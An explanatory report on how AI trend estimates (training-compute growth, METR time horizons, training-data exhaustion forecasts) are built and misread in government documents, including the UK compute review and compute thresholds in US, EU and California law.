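# Misreadings of AI trend data in policy documents and official speeches

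## What an AI trend estimate says, and what counts as misreading it

An AI trend estimate is a rate of change that researchers fit to past data about artificial intelligence, such as the growth in the computing that developers use to train models. Governments quote these figures in speeches, strategies and the explanatory text of laws, often to justify spending or argue for acting soon. Sometimes they claim more than the researchers found, or something different.

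Most AI trend numbers come from a few sources. Epoch AI, a research group, keeps a public database of AI models and fits trends to it. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit, measures the length of software tasks that AI systems can finish. Stanford University's annual AI Index gathers figures from many sources, including Epoch AI. AI companies publish numbers about their own models and occasionally about the whole field.

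### How researchers make a trend estimate

Training compute is a good example of the procedure. It is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

Someone first has to decide which models count. Epoch AI includes a model if its paper has more than 1,000 citations, if it set a record on a recognised benchmark, if it matters historically or if many people use it. Then each model needs a number, and many developers do not publish one. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database, describes two main ways round this. For language models, multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (word pieces), by the number of passes over the data and by six gives a good approximation. The other way starts from the hardware. OpenAI disclosed that its image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 days of work by a V100 chip.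 That chip can do 125 trillion operations a second at best, and Epoch AI assumed that the training run achieved 30% of this:

2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

Each entry in the database has a confidence grade. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" a factor of 10, and "speculative" a factor of about 31, all as 90% intervals. GPT-4 is graded speculative because Epoch AI had only second-hand reports to work from. Errors that large make a statement about one model unreliable, but a trend line fitted to many models can still be accurate if the errors aren't all in the same direction.

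Steady exponential growth looks like a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so Epoch AI fitted log₁₀ C = a + bt, where C is compute and t is time in years. The yearly growth factor is then g = 10ᵇ. To test how much the estimate depends on which models were in the sample, Epoch AI redrew the sample 1,000 times and fitted the line again each time. For notable models from 2010 to May 2024, it found that compute grew by a factor of 4.1 per year, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. This interval applies only to the slope of the line fitted to past data, so it doesn't account for the chance that growth speeds up or slows down later.

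It also leaves out the choice of sample, which can matter more. In the same analysis, the ten largest models at any time grew by a factor of 5.3 a year over the whole period but only 4.2 after 2018. The post-2018 figure falls to 3.3 if it includes two game-playing outliers, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Notable language models grew by a factor of 9.5 a year, which Epoch AI thinks is mostly because they started small and were catching up. The interval for notable models since February 2022 ran from 1.5 to 11.8. Epoch AI recommended "4-5x/year" as the summary. An official could cite a real source for 9.5 but would mislead anyone who took it as the growth rate for the whole field.

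### Growth per year and doubling time

Some sources give a yearly factor and others a doubling time. If a quantity grows g times a year and doubles every T months, then g raised to the power T/12 equals 2, so

T = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

Growth of 4 times a year means a doubling every 6 months, because quadrupling is two doublings. A doubling time of T months means growth of 2^(12/T) times a year, so 3.4 months converts to about 11.5 times a year. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) gives that 3.4-month doubling time for the largest training runs since 2012. The body of the same post, headed *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, gives "roughly a factor of 10 each year", which converts to 3.6 months. The two figures agree well enough for data that OpenAI aimed to get right within a factor of 2 or 3. The newest figure, in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* as updated on November 5, 2026, is 5 times a year for frontier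 language models since 2020, which is a doubling every 5.2 months.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over five years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law, as OpenAI put it | 1.4× | 24 months | 6× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 (Epoch AI) | 2.5× | 9 months | 98× |
| Training compute of notable models, 2010 to May 2024 (Epoch AI) | 4.1× | 5.9 months | 1,200× |
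| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 (Epoch AI) | 5× | 5.2 months | 3,100× |
| Largest training runs, 2012 to 2018 (OpenAI) | 11.5× | 3.4 months | 200,000× |

The last column shows why differences of a month or two matter. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), a paper on predicting the fate of AI policies, states that frontier training compute doubles "roughly every five to ten months" and cites a 2022 paper by Sevilla and colleagues and the AI Index together for that range. Over five years, compute would grow by a factor of 4,096 at the fast end and 64 at the slow end. A reader who wants to quote the range cannot tell which source each end came from.

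### Measurement, estimate, projection, forecast

A measurement records an observation, such as OpenAI's figure of 2,500 chip-days for iGPT-L. The figure of 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP for the same model is an estimate, because Epoch AI had to assume the number format and what share of their peak speed the chips reached.

A conditional projection estimates what will happen if a trend continues. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) makes one for governments that regulate models above a compute threshold and need to know how many models their rules will cover. It projects that if then-current trends continue, developers will have released between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% interval, median 165).

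A personal forecast adds judgement to a trend or relies on judgement alone. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by a METR staff member, separates the trend from the writer's judgement in forecasting METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI agent completes with 50% success. The trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The writer suspected that growth had sped up and guessed 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours early in the year, and the writer then called the forecasts much too conservative. Surveys of experts pool judgements of this kind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI researchers' median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 a year later.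 Both dates come from judgement rather than a fitted trend, and the answers vary substantially with the wording of the question.

### Four errors

The simplest mistake is to state a projection as certain. OpenAI's 2018 post recommended preparing for far more capable systems "as long as this trend continues", and warned that past trends cannot show how long the growth will last. Dropping that condition turns a description of six past years into an unconditional forecast. Even with the condition, a projection depends on which curve is fitted to the data. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons and concluded that the fastest growth was already over. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* argues against such fits because small differences in early data produce very different ceilings.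 Events so far have favoured METR, whose page warned by May 2026 that its tasks could no longer reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

Officials can also mistake the cost of one training run for the cost of developing a model. The final run produces the released model, but development also includes earlier experiments and failed runs, staff, data and hardware. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) put research staff at 22–33% of development cost for the models it examined, even excluding share-based pay. DeepSeek's $5.6 million is the best-known figure to be misread this way. People have similarly used METR's time-horizon chart as evidence that machines will soon match skilled humans at most work, as The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes, though the chart's tasks cover only programming and AI research. METR explains that an eight-hour time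 horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs, partly because most jobs lack the clean, automatically scored tasks in its tests.

Another misreading is to treat a forecast range as a deadline. Epoch AI found that training runs were getting 1.4 times longer each year, while economic reasoning suggests that runs beyond about nine months are not worthwhile. If current trends continue, runs would reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. The statement "Training runs will hit their limit by 2027" keeps the central year but omits the interval and the condition that current trends continue. Forecasts that training data would run out have been misread in the same way.

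The fourth error is citing a superseded figure, one that its own authors or better data had already replaced. An official who understands the figure correctly can still make this error by relying on an old document. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) changed the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, mainly because METR had changed its set of tasks. Weeks later, METR fixed a modelling mistake, and the correction lowered the results of recent models by up to 20%, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

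### How readers handle exponentials and ranges

Psychologists and economists have tested how people read both parts of a trend estimate, the exponential curve and the range, but their examples were epidemics, floods and aid programmes, not AI.

People tend to perceive exponential growth as closer to linear than it is. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* recounts that researchers have documented this since the 1970s, even among people with advanced mathematical training. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) asked 459 students at Swiss universities about a country with 974 infections. One group was told that cases grew 26% a day and asked how many there would be after 30 days. The answer is about a million, but 90% guessed too low, and the median guess was 15,000. When the question gave a doubling time of three days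 instead, 67% guessed too low and the median rose to 256,000. Students asked how long cases would take to reach a million did much better, with a median answer of 30 days, which is correct.

Doubling times are therefore the better way to state growth, though still not a good one. The bias makes people underestimate growth, so it cannot explain why an official would overstate it. It may help explain why listeners let such errors pass. Giving a doubling time of 3.4 months instead of 6 sounds like a small mistake, but it overstates growth over five years by a factor of 200.

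On ranges there is direct evidence from officials. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, ran experiments with policymakers, aid staff and researchers, mainly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops, where 162 of 526 eligible attendees took part. Participants stated what they expected a programme to achieve, saw a study result with a confidence interval, and answered again. A reader who follows probability theory gives the new result the weight

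k = (variance of prior belief) / (variance of prior belief + variance of the study)

so a wide interval should move them less. The participants' weights changed too little with the width of the interval. They also came out overconfident: a 95% interval built from their beliefs would be 31% narrower than the theory allows. Policymakers showed no significantly greater bias than researchers did. All of them responded better to precision when they saw sample sizes in place of confidence intervals.

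An official may also disregard the range and keep their earlier opinion. In *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues showed 217 policymakers at the Paris climate conference a range of model forecasts for warming by 2100, in one of three formats. About 19% adopted the forecasts almost exactly and 61% moved towards them, but overall the policymakers' answers stayed closer to their earlier beliefs than to the forecasts. Those who saw a chart with a dot for every model moved closer to the forecasts than those who saw only the range.

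*The boundary effect* (Teigen, Løhre and Hohle, 2018) reports the experiment most directly relevant to deadlines. Its 248 American participants judged two geologists' predictions of how far a flood would reach. The first geologist gave a 50% chance of 4–7 km and the second a 90% chance of 2–9 km, forecasts that could describe the same expectation. The water reached 2, 3, 8 or 9 km, depending on the version. On a seven-point scale of correctness, the first geologist scored 3.17 and the second 6.06. Participants treated the ends of the range as the boundary between right and wrong, even though the first geologist had given a 50% chance that the water would stop outside the range.

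Readers differ in which end of a range they focus on. In an early study by Johnson and Slovic, reviewed in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, about half the respondents thought the highest number in a range was the correct one. *Seeing What You Want to See* found that people's worldviews also influenced how they read an ambiguous range, but less so once the researchers had made the correct reading clear. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* recommends giving a central estimate along with the range and clearly distinguishing the two.

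### The test for a misreading

An official statement is a misreading if its source did not support it on the day the official made it. We compare the statement with its source on the quantity, the number and its range, any condition attached, and the date. Rounding 4.1 to 4 does not count as a misreading.

Whether a statement reports an estimate correctly can depend solely on its date. In August 2025, METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about two and a quarter hours. In January 2026, it revised the estimate to 214 minutes, over three and a half hours. A minister who quoted the first figure in December 2025 would have reported METR's estimate correctly, but the same sentence in February 2026 would have contained a superseded figure.

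Whether an official misread an estimate depends on how they reported it, not on whether it came true. The METR staff member's 24 hours was one person's median guess, so an official who announced it as a certainty would have misread it even if the models had then reached exactly 24 hours. Presenting it as one person's median guess would have been faithful, however quickly the models then exceeded it.

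Misreadings come to light when a parliament publishes transcripts, a journalist checks a speech, or someone requests documents. Private briefings rarely leave a public record. The known cases can therefore show how misreadings happen, but not how common they are, and a count by country would partly reflect how much each government publishes.

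## 2018–2026: Training-compute figures that outlived their data

On May 16, 2018, OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. The newest system in its data dated from December 2017. In March 2023, an expert panel advising the British government still gave 3.4 months as the current doubling time, although newer work had put it close to six months.

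### How OpenAI arrived at 3.4 months

OpenAI charted fifteen systems, from AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that many people credit with starting the deep-learning boom, to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against themselves. It chose fairly well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail to estimate how much. It measured compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or about 10²⁰ operations. Training AlexNet took 0.0058 petaflop/s-days.

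The 3.4-month doubling time comes from a line fitted to all fifteen systems, while the post's 300,000-fold rise compares only AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. The two figures are still consistent. A 300,000-fold rise is 18.2 doublings, and the two systems appeared 61 months apart, which works out to 3.4 months per doubling.

Some of the estimates were rough. For Google's translation system, OpenAI started from a training run on 96 chips. The production version was trained on 100 to 1,000 times as much data, but with one pass instead of ten, so it should have needed 10 to 100 times the compute. OpenAI multiplied by the geometric mean, about 32. But guesses like this can't explain why the figure was high. If OpenAI had been wrong by a factor of three about both AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, in opposite directions, the doubling time between them would still have been 2.9 or 4.1 months.

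The choice of systems mattered more. OpenAI's appendix lists well-known results that needed little compute, including the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Training that model took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, only 15 times as much as AlexNet had taken five years earlier. OpenAI reasonably left these results out of the trend because it was studying the largest runs, so the 3.4-month doubling time never described AI training in general.

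OpenAI also expected cost to limit the growth in training compute eventually. But it believed the largest runs used hardware worth single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, so the trend could continue for "several more years" if the economic incentive was there. In November 2019 it added data going back to 1959, which showed compute doubling about every two years until 2012. In the addendum, OpenAI called the period after that "the modern era, from 2012 to now" and repeated the 3.4-month doubling time, but the newest system in its data was still AlphaZero, from December 2017.

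### The estimates that replaced it

By 2021 there was evidence that compute for the largest training runs was growing much more slowly than a 3.4-month doubling. Alex Lyzhov added seven later models to OpenAI's data and found that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero in 2017. If compute had doubled every 3.4 months, it would have used more than 500 times as much. Lohn and Musser (2022) projected what training would cost if the 3.4-month doubling continued, and concluded that the growth was unsustainable and that a slowdown might already have begun.

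*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) summarised both analyses and refitted the trend with far more data. Its dataset covered 123 milestone systems going back to 1952 and counted only the final training run of each. For the 98 models from 2010 to early 2022, compute doubled every 5.6 months, with a 95% interval of 5.0 to 6.2. Before 2010 it had doubled about every 21 months, close to Moore's law.

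Sevilla later co-founded Epoch AI, whose estimates have stayed similar, at 4 to 5 times a year. The newest, 5 times a year for frontier language models, is slightly faster than doubling every six months, so the estimates did not keep falling after the drop from OpenAI's number.

| Estimate | Models | Period | Doubling time | Growth over five years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 15 compute-heavy systems | 2012 to 2017 | 3.4 months | 200,000× |
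| Lyzhov, 2021 | OpenAI's systems plus 7 later ones | 2018 to 2020 | over 24 months | under 6× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022, all models | 98 | 2010 to 2022 | 5.6 months | 1,700× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022, large-scale models only | 16 | September 2015 to 2022 | 9.9 months | 67× |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.9 months | 1,200× |
| Epoch AI, November 2026 | frontier language models | since 2020 | 5.2 months | 3,100× |

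The 9.9-month doubling time for large-scale models is the figure closest to what OpenAI set out to measure, and it is nearly three times as long as OpenAI's. But it is based on 16 models and has an interval of 7.7 to 17.1 months. Sevilla and colleagues thought the apparently slow growth might be noise.

### Why the early figure ran high

OpenAI's estimate of a 3.4-month doubling time, published without an interval, was about right for the years it covered. Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to the same period, from AlexNet to AlphaZero, and got a doubling time of 3.7 months from 31 models, twice as many as OpenAI had used. Even with the larger sample, their interval ran from 2.8 to 6.2 months, so they could not rule out a six-month doubling time.

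For the years after AlphaZero, up to February 2022, the same method gave a doubling time of 4.5 months. Fitting both periods together gave 5.7 months, slower growth than in either period alone. This can happen because lines fitted separately don't have to meet. The first line ended in 2017 at 10²¹ operations, and the second started at 5 × 10¹⁹, twenty times lower. Seven very large systems had tilted the first line upwards, and without them it would have ended at 10²⁰.

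The paper's preferred explanation is that OpenAI had mixed two kinds of model. In late 2015 a few companies began spending far more on flagship projects such as AlphaGo, which used 10 to 100 times as much compute as other models of the time. A trend line drawn from ordinary models in 2012 to flagships in 2017 makes that jump in spending look like steady growth, but a company can go from a small budget to a very large one only once. By outside estimates, AlphaGo Zero cost $35 million and GPT-3, three years later, cost $4.6 million. These figures are rough, but they suggest that budgets had already jumped by 2017. From then on, the compute used by flagship models doubled every 8.7 months.

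Sevilla and colleagues were not confident in separating large-scale models from the rest. They first picked out the large-scale models by eye, then set a cut-off that reproduced their choice, and they allowed that there might be a single trend that slowed after 2017. They also warned against fitting lines to record-setting models, because outliers dominate such fits. Under either explanation, the 3.4-month doubling time described 2012 to 2017 and was a poor guide to the years after.

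### What the difference does over five years

Over five years, a 3.4-month doubling multiplies compute by about 200,000 and a six-month doubling by only about 1,000.

OpenAI's own remarks on cost show how expensive the trend would have become. If the hardware for one of the largest runs in 2018 cost $5 million and, for simplicity, chips never got cheaper, five years of doubling every six months would bring the hardware cost of the largest run to $5 billion. Doubling every 3.4 months would bring it to $1 trillion, which was the entire world's annual hardware budget. Even if chips had come to provide ten times as much compute per dollar, the faster trend would have required $100 billion of hardware. That trend could perhaps continue for a few more years, as OpenAI wrote, but it had to slow before long.

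The trend line that Sevilla and colleagues fitted to large-scale models rose from 4 × 10²¹ operations in September 2015 to 8 × 10²³ in early 2022, a factor of 200. Doubling every 3.4 months would have multiplied training compute by more than 6 million over the same period.

### The figure in a British government review

The only confirmed official use of the 3.4-month figure after 2022 is in the UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023). The review is an example of how an old figure can remain in use alongside a newer one, but one case is not enough to tell how many governments repeated the 3.4-month figure.

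The government had asked a panel of five experts what computing the country would need over the next decade. Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and a vice-president of research at Google, led the panel. The first chapter of its report cites OpenAI for the statement that "computational demand to train AI is currently doubling every 3-4 months". The next sentence dates the analysis to 2018 and gives its scope as the "modern era" beginning with AlexNet.

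The attribution is correct, "3-4 months" is an acceptable rounding of 3.4, and the panel told readers how old the analysis was. But using "currently" was a mild misreading, because the data had ended more than five years earlier and Sevilla and colleagues had published the newer estimate in February 2022. "Computational demand to train AI" is also broader than what OpenAI measured, which was the compute used in some of the largest runs.

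The phrase "modern era" may explain the misreading. It comes from OpenAI's 2019 addendum, where the era runs "from 2012 to now". Someone who read that page in 2022 could easily have taken "now" to mean 2022.

The panel also had the better number. Later in the same chapter, its report gives the doubling time for compute use at the frontier of AI as six months, without mentioning the earlier figure. One of the footnotes cites the public dataset that Sevilla and others had built. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, had also told the review in written evidence that the compute for notable systems was doubling every six months and had grown 55 million-fold in twelve years.

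The UK government report also implies other growth rates. The first chapter says the compute requirements of the largest models have grown by a factor of 10 billion since 2010, which is 33 doublings in twelve or thirteen years, or one every four to five months. The panel's introduction gives the same factor for "the last 10 years", or one doubling every 3.6 months. The panel's 10 billion and GovAI's 55 million needn't match, since the largest models are a different group from the notable ones. But a reader looking for a single doubling time in the report could find anything from three months to six. Different people probably drafted these passages from different sources without anyone comparing them.

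The outdated doubling time seems to have done little harm. The panel's main request for AI was a national resource of at least 3,000 top-specification chips by summer 2023. It justified this by citing shortages, which didn't require a doubling time. Researchers had access to fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in public facilities, while Italy's Leonardo machine alone had 14,000. Had anyone applied a doubling time to the ten years the panel was planning for, the choice would have mattered, because 3.4 months gives growth of about 40 billion-fold and six months gives about a million-fold. The government internally projected that demand for high-performance computing in general might be up to 2.7 times larger by 2032.

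Nobody appears to have corrected the sentence. The web page for the UK government's *Future of Compute Review* (2022) lists its last update as 6 March 2023, the date on the final report.

An American plan from the same winter apparently did not draw on OpenAI's post, since none of its 55 endnotes cites it. Congress had set up the NAIRR Task Force to design shared computing for AI researchers, and in January 2023 it received the group's plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023). The task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years, based on recent prices for advanced computing, estimates of how much researchers would use, and the expected growth of the research community. It wanted to spend $750 million on new resources every two years, keep each purchase in service for six years, and have at least one machine that could train a model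 with a trillion parameters. Buying in stages is a sensible hedge for a planner who doesn't know the growth rate, since each new purchase can make up for a wrong guess in the last one.

### Compute thresholds in law

Some respondents to the British review wanted the government to do more than buy computers. GovAI (2023) argued that the most advanced systems, which developers build with very large amounts of compute, tend to have capabilities that are hard to predict and not necessarily beneficial. In line with this concern, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, suggested that companies should have to report training runs above a certain size and might later need a licence for them.

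By the end of 2023, the US government had adopted a reporting rule based on training compute. The European Union and California later set their own thresholds.

| Text | Threshold | What follows above it | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 (revoked January 2025) | 10²⁶ operations | Developer reports to the federal government on training and safety tests | Secretary of Commerce |
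| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ operations | Law presumes "systemic risk"; developer must evaluate the model, reduce risks and report serious incidents | European Commission |
| California SB 53, September 2025 | 10²⁶ operations | Model counts as a "frontier model"; developer publishes a transparency report when releasing it | State legislature |

Lawmakers wanted to regulate the most capable models, which seemed most likely to help someone build a weapon or to behave in ways their developers couldn't control. But capability is hard to define in a statute, and nobody can test it until the model exists. Training compute is a single number that a developer can estimate before starting a run and a regulator can check against records of chips and time. A high threshold also spares nearly all small companies and university groups, which couldn't afford a run that large.

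OpenAI had given similar reasons for studying compute. Its 2018 post described algorithms and data as difficult to track and compute as "unusually quantifiable", and called compute per model "the number most likely to correlate to how powerful our best models are". The post also contained the main objection to thresholds, since it listed important results that had needed very little compute.

None of the three legal texts states a growth rate, so they contain no trend claim to misread. They also show that their drafters knew the compute threshold was only a rough proxy for danger. A recital of the EU AI Act calls compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and provides for changing the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. Under the Act, a developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below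 it as posing such a risk. The American order set the threshold at 10²⁶ only until the Commerce Secretary had defined technical conditions, which the Secretary then had to keep up to date.

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations may have rested on a mistaken assumption that the most capable models would continue to be those trained with the most compute. The trend figures never covered that question, but the assumption was reasonable in October 2023. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4, then the best-known model, had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold seemed likely to cover only the next generation of models. With compute growing fivefold a year, the largest training runs would cross it about a year after GPT-4.

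### Kaplan's disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had accounted for most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

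This matters most in California, where SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. If Kaplan counts the same way, most of the year's Claude models were not "frontier models" under the law, and the duty to publish a transparency report did not apply to them. A company that has trained even one model above the threshold keeps its other duties as a "frontier developer", so parts of the law would still apply to Anthropic. The European threshold is ten times lower, and the same models could easily exceed it.

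Kaplan's statement also casts some doubt on the newest trend estimate. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020. A line that starts there and rises fivefold each year, the rate that Epoch AI gives for frontier language models, reaches roughly 5 × 10²⁷ by mid-2026, about fifty times the level that most Claude models stayed under. Part of the gap depends on how "frontier" is defined, since a model can lead on capability without being among the largest. But developers now disclose little, and a trend fitted to outside estimates is reliable only if the errors aren't all in the same direction. Kaplan's statement suggests that outsiders mostly overestimated the Claude models. If they have overestimated other recent models too, the current growth figure is also too high, as OpenAI's was, though for a different reason. An official who quoted it in November 2026 would still have reported the best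 estimate available.

Anthropic can need a lot of compute even if its training runs are small. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate that the company's spending on compute is growing fourfold each year. Much of that spending presumably goes on experiments and on running the models for customers, and a threshold on the training of a single model doesn't count most of it.

Defenders of thresholds reply that governments can change the number. Lennart Heim, who had worked with Sevilla on the 2022 trend paper, and Leonie Koessler made this case in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They called compute an imperfect proxy for risk but the best available first filter. They argued that regulators should use it to decide which models to examine, then test those models to judge the risk. They also expected regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures as the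 technology changed. Sara Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), was much less hopeful because she thought the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changing too fast.

Heim and Koessler are right that a filter doesn't have to be exact, but updating it is hard. Suppose that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. After two years, a developer can match a 10²⁶ model with about 10²⁵ operations, so a regulator who still wants to catch such a model has to cut the threshold to a ninth. The lower threshold also catches every less efficient model trained with that much compute, even if it isn't especially capable, and there will be many of those. The projection for 10²⁵, the current European threshold, was 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028. Raising the threshold would spare the weaker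 models but miss more of the efficient ones. No single figure solves both problems, which is a good reason for the Commission to have the power to designate a model whatever its compute.

Regulators will also need the developers' own figures if outside estimates are as far off as Kaplan suggests. Some regulators have more power to update the thresholds than others. The Commission can amend the European threshold by a delegated act, without passing a new law. The American order lapsed before the Commerce Department had replaced it with a final rule. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definition of a frontier model, but only the legislature can change it. The first recommendation is due by January 1, 2027.

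## 2022–2026: Forecasts that training data would run out, read as deadlines

Training a model with more compute usually requires more text, so a shortage of text could slow AI down even if chips stayed plentiful. In November 2022, Epoch AI projected that developers would run out of high-quality text before 2026. In June 2024, it moved the date to between 2026 and 2032. Both projections assumed that current trends would continue, and Epoch AI did not expect progress to stop when the text ran out. Journalists nevertheless wrote about a "cutoff" and a "cliff", and Stanford's AI Index printed the old dates while Epoch AI was revising them.

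### How Epoch AI got its first dates

*Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) estimated how much data existed and how fast developers' use of it was growing, then projected when use would catch up with supply.

For language, they separated high-quality text, the kind developers commonly use to train large language models, from everything else. They treated high-quality text as roughly half web-scraped material and half curated sources such as books and scientific papers, which gave a stock of about 10 trillion tokens.

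They projected the growth of datasets in two ways. One was to extend the past trend, which they warned was likely to mislead because an abnormally large rise in compute had supported it. The other was to start from the compute that developers would probably have in future years and calculate the dataset that would make the best use of it. For this they used the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which imply that a developer gets the best model for a given amount of compute by training on about 20 tokens per parameter. With C for compute and D for tokens, Epoch AI's approximation for training compute then becomes

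C ≈ 6 × (D/20) × D, which gives D ≈ √(20C/6)

The ideal dataset therefore grows with the square root of compute. A hundred times more compute calls for ten times more text.

The table gives the median year in which use would reach the stock, with 90% intervals.

| Type of data | Extending the past trend | Based on future compute |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024 (2023 to 2025) | 2024 (2023 to 2025) |
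| Low-quality text | 2032 (2028 to 2039) | 2040 (2034 to 2048) |
| Images | 2046 (2037 to 2062) | 2038 (2032 to 2049) |

Epoch AI summarised these results as "before 2026" for high-quality text, 2030 to 2050 for low-quality text and 2030 to 2060 for images. For high-quality text, both medians fell in 2024 and both intervals ended just before 2026. Fortune (2024) later said the paper had forecast a "2026 cutoff", which mistakes the date by which the text would very probably have run out for the date when it would run out.

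On the same page, Epoch AI cautioned that its conclusions all relied on "unrealistic assumptions", namely that the trends in data use and production would continue and that nobody would find a much more efficient way to use data. It also polled some of its team on whether a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040, and the average answer was a 20% chance. The team therefore projected that high-quality text would run out within about three years, but thought that data probably wouldn't hold AI back much for the next eighteen. These views are consistent because the projection left out the ways round a shortage and the forecast included them. Quoting only the projection would make Epoch AI's view seem far more alarming than it was.

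### Why the date moved in 2024

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the stock of usable public text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It projected that developers would fully use this stock between 2026 and 2032 (80% interval), with a median of 2028.

Their estimate started with the size of Google's index. In the full paper, Villalobos and colleagues put this at about 250 billion web pages, with 7,000 bytes of plain text on the average page and four bytes to a token:

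250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

All three numbers are uncertain, especially the page count, which could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. A simulation using the full ranges gave a median of 510 trillion tokens and a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Much of that text is not worth training on. The authors judged from filtering experiments that developers could use between 10% and 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without losing much performance. Because a model can learn from the same text several times, they then counted repetition as increasing the stock by up to five times. For example, keeping a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens and using each three times gives about 300 trillion. The headline figure is therefore larger than the amount of distinct text, which in this example is about 100 trillion tokens.

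The forecast of data use gives equal weight to two projections. The first extends a line fitted to about 80 language models published from 2010 to 2024. Their training datasets grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.9 to 3.0, and the largest were typically around 10 trillion tokens. The second projection is based on compute. The two agree closely until about 2030, after which limits on electricity, chips and money slow the second.

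The date moved mainly because the estimate of supply had grown. Other researchers had found that carefully filtered web text, which is far more plentiful than curated collections, could train better models than those collections could. That raised the estimate of high-quality text about fivefold. Allowing for repeated training on the same text raised it again, by a factor of two to five. In all, the estimated stock rose from about 10 trillion tokens to 300 trillion.

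A thirtyfold increase postpones the problem by only ln 30 / ln 2.4 ≈ 3.9 years if use grows 2.4-fold a year. That is almost exactly how far the median moved, from 2024 to 2028.

The 2022 projection of demand was about right. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on 15 trillion tokens, more than the earlier estimate of all high-quality text. Developers reached the supposed limit roughly on schedule and went past it because text that Epoch AI had not counted as high-quality turned out to be good enough to train on.

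### A worked example

Suppose that the largest dataset had 15 trillion tokens in spring 2024 and grows 2.5 times a year, while the stock S stays fixed. The time until the dataset is as large as the stock is

t = ln(S / 15 trillion) / ln 2.5

| Stock of text | Years from spring 2024 | Stock fully used |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens | 2.1 | mid-2026 |
| 300 trillion tokens | 3.3 | second half of 2027 |
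| 1,000 trillion tokens | 4.6 | late 2028 |

A tenfold difference in the stock changes the date by only two and a half years. The growth rate matters about as much. With a stock of 300 trillion, threefold annual growth would bring the date forward to early 2027, and 1.9-fold annual growth would delay it to the end of 2028. Epoch AI's range extends to 2032 partly because Epoch also allowed for a slowdown in compute growth.

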